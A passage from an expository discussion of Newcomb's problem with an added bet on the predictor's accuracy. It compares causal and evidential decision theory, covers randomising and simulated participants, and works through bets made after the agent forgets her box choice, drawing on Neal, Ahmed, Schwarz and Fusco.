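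Her final choice then depends on exactly when she last pressed it, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a thought about dinner. A predictor would have to simulate her in detail to be right even 80% of the time. Some versions of such problems forbid participants to randomise, which Neal concludes amounts to forbidding them to use CDT.

This argument only partly succeeds. Someone who chooses stage by stage, as Schwarz recommends, doesn't waver, and a predictor could learn how such people tend to choose. Neal objects that many participants would waver, and that a thoughtful person wouldn't let her first impression decide. But Ahmed needs only some followers of CDT who choose stage by stage, and he could invite only those people to play.

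If the predictor does simulate participants, Neal finds that the complaint no longer applies. Suppose a participant thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and expects the other run to take one box and bet "right". If she does the same, the real participant gets $125. If she instead takes both boxes and bets "wrong", the real participant gets $175 if she is the real one. But if she is the simulation, her choice leaves the real participant with an empty box and a lost bet, for a total of −$75. The average is $50, so CDT agrees with EDT that she should take one box and bet "right".

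### Betting without remembering the first choice

Suppose an agent chooses her boxes and then forgets how many she took. She still has to bet on whether the prediction was right.

If the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both, as Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require, she has lost nothing. Let x be the probability that she took one box. The probability that the prediction was right is

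xR + (1 − x)R = R

whatever x is. She should bet "right" if R is above 0.75, just as she would have if she had remembered.

Neal allows that the two accuracies could differ, in which case the forgotten choice matters. Suppose the predictor is right about 95% of people who take one box but only 60% of people who take both. If she remembers taking one, she should bet "right", which is worth $20 on average. If she remembers taking both, she should bet "wrong", which is worth $15. If she can't remember and thinks the two choices equally likely, her probability that the prediction was right is 0.775. She should then bet "right", but this is worth only $2.50 on average, compared with $17.50 if she had a record of her choice.

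Knowing her own tendencies can make up much of the difference. If she takes one box nine times in ten, betting "right" without a record earns her $16.50 on average, and remembering her choice would raise that only to $19.50. If the chance that she took one box is below 3 in 7, she should bet "wrong" instead.

A predictor with an impressive overall record can still be right about everyone who takes both boxes and wrong about everyone who takes one. Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection that when he first met Newcomb's problem, he supposed the predictor could be right about 90% of the time simply by expecting everyone to take both boxes. An agent who remembers what she did can't lose her bet on whether such a predictor was right, but one who has forgotten, and knows only that 90% of people take both, bets that it was right and loses $75 one time in ten.

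She may also need to remember how she reached her choice, because remembering only that she took one box may not tell her which bet to make. In one of Schwarz's versions, the predictor can foresee whether she will decide or remain undecided, but not what she will do if she remains undecided. The prediction is almost certainly right if she made up her mind, but if she never did, it was a guess and she should bet "wrong". If she has forgotten which happened, and u is the probability that she was undecided, the prediction was right with a probability of about 1 − u/2, so she should bet "right" only if u is below one half.
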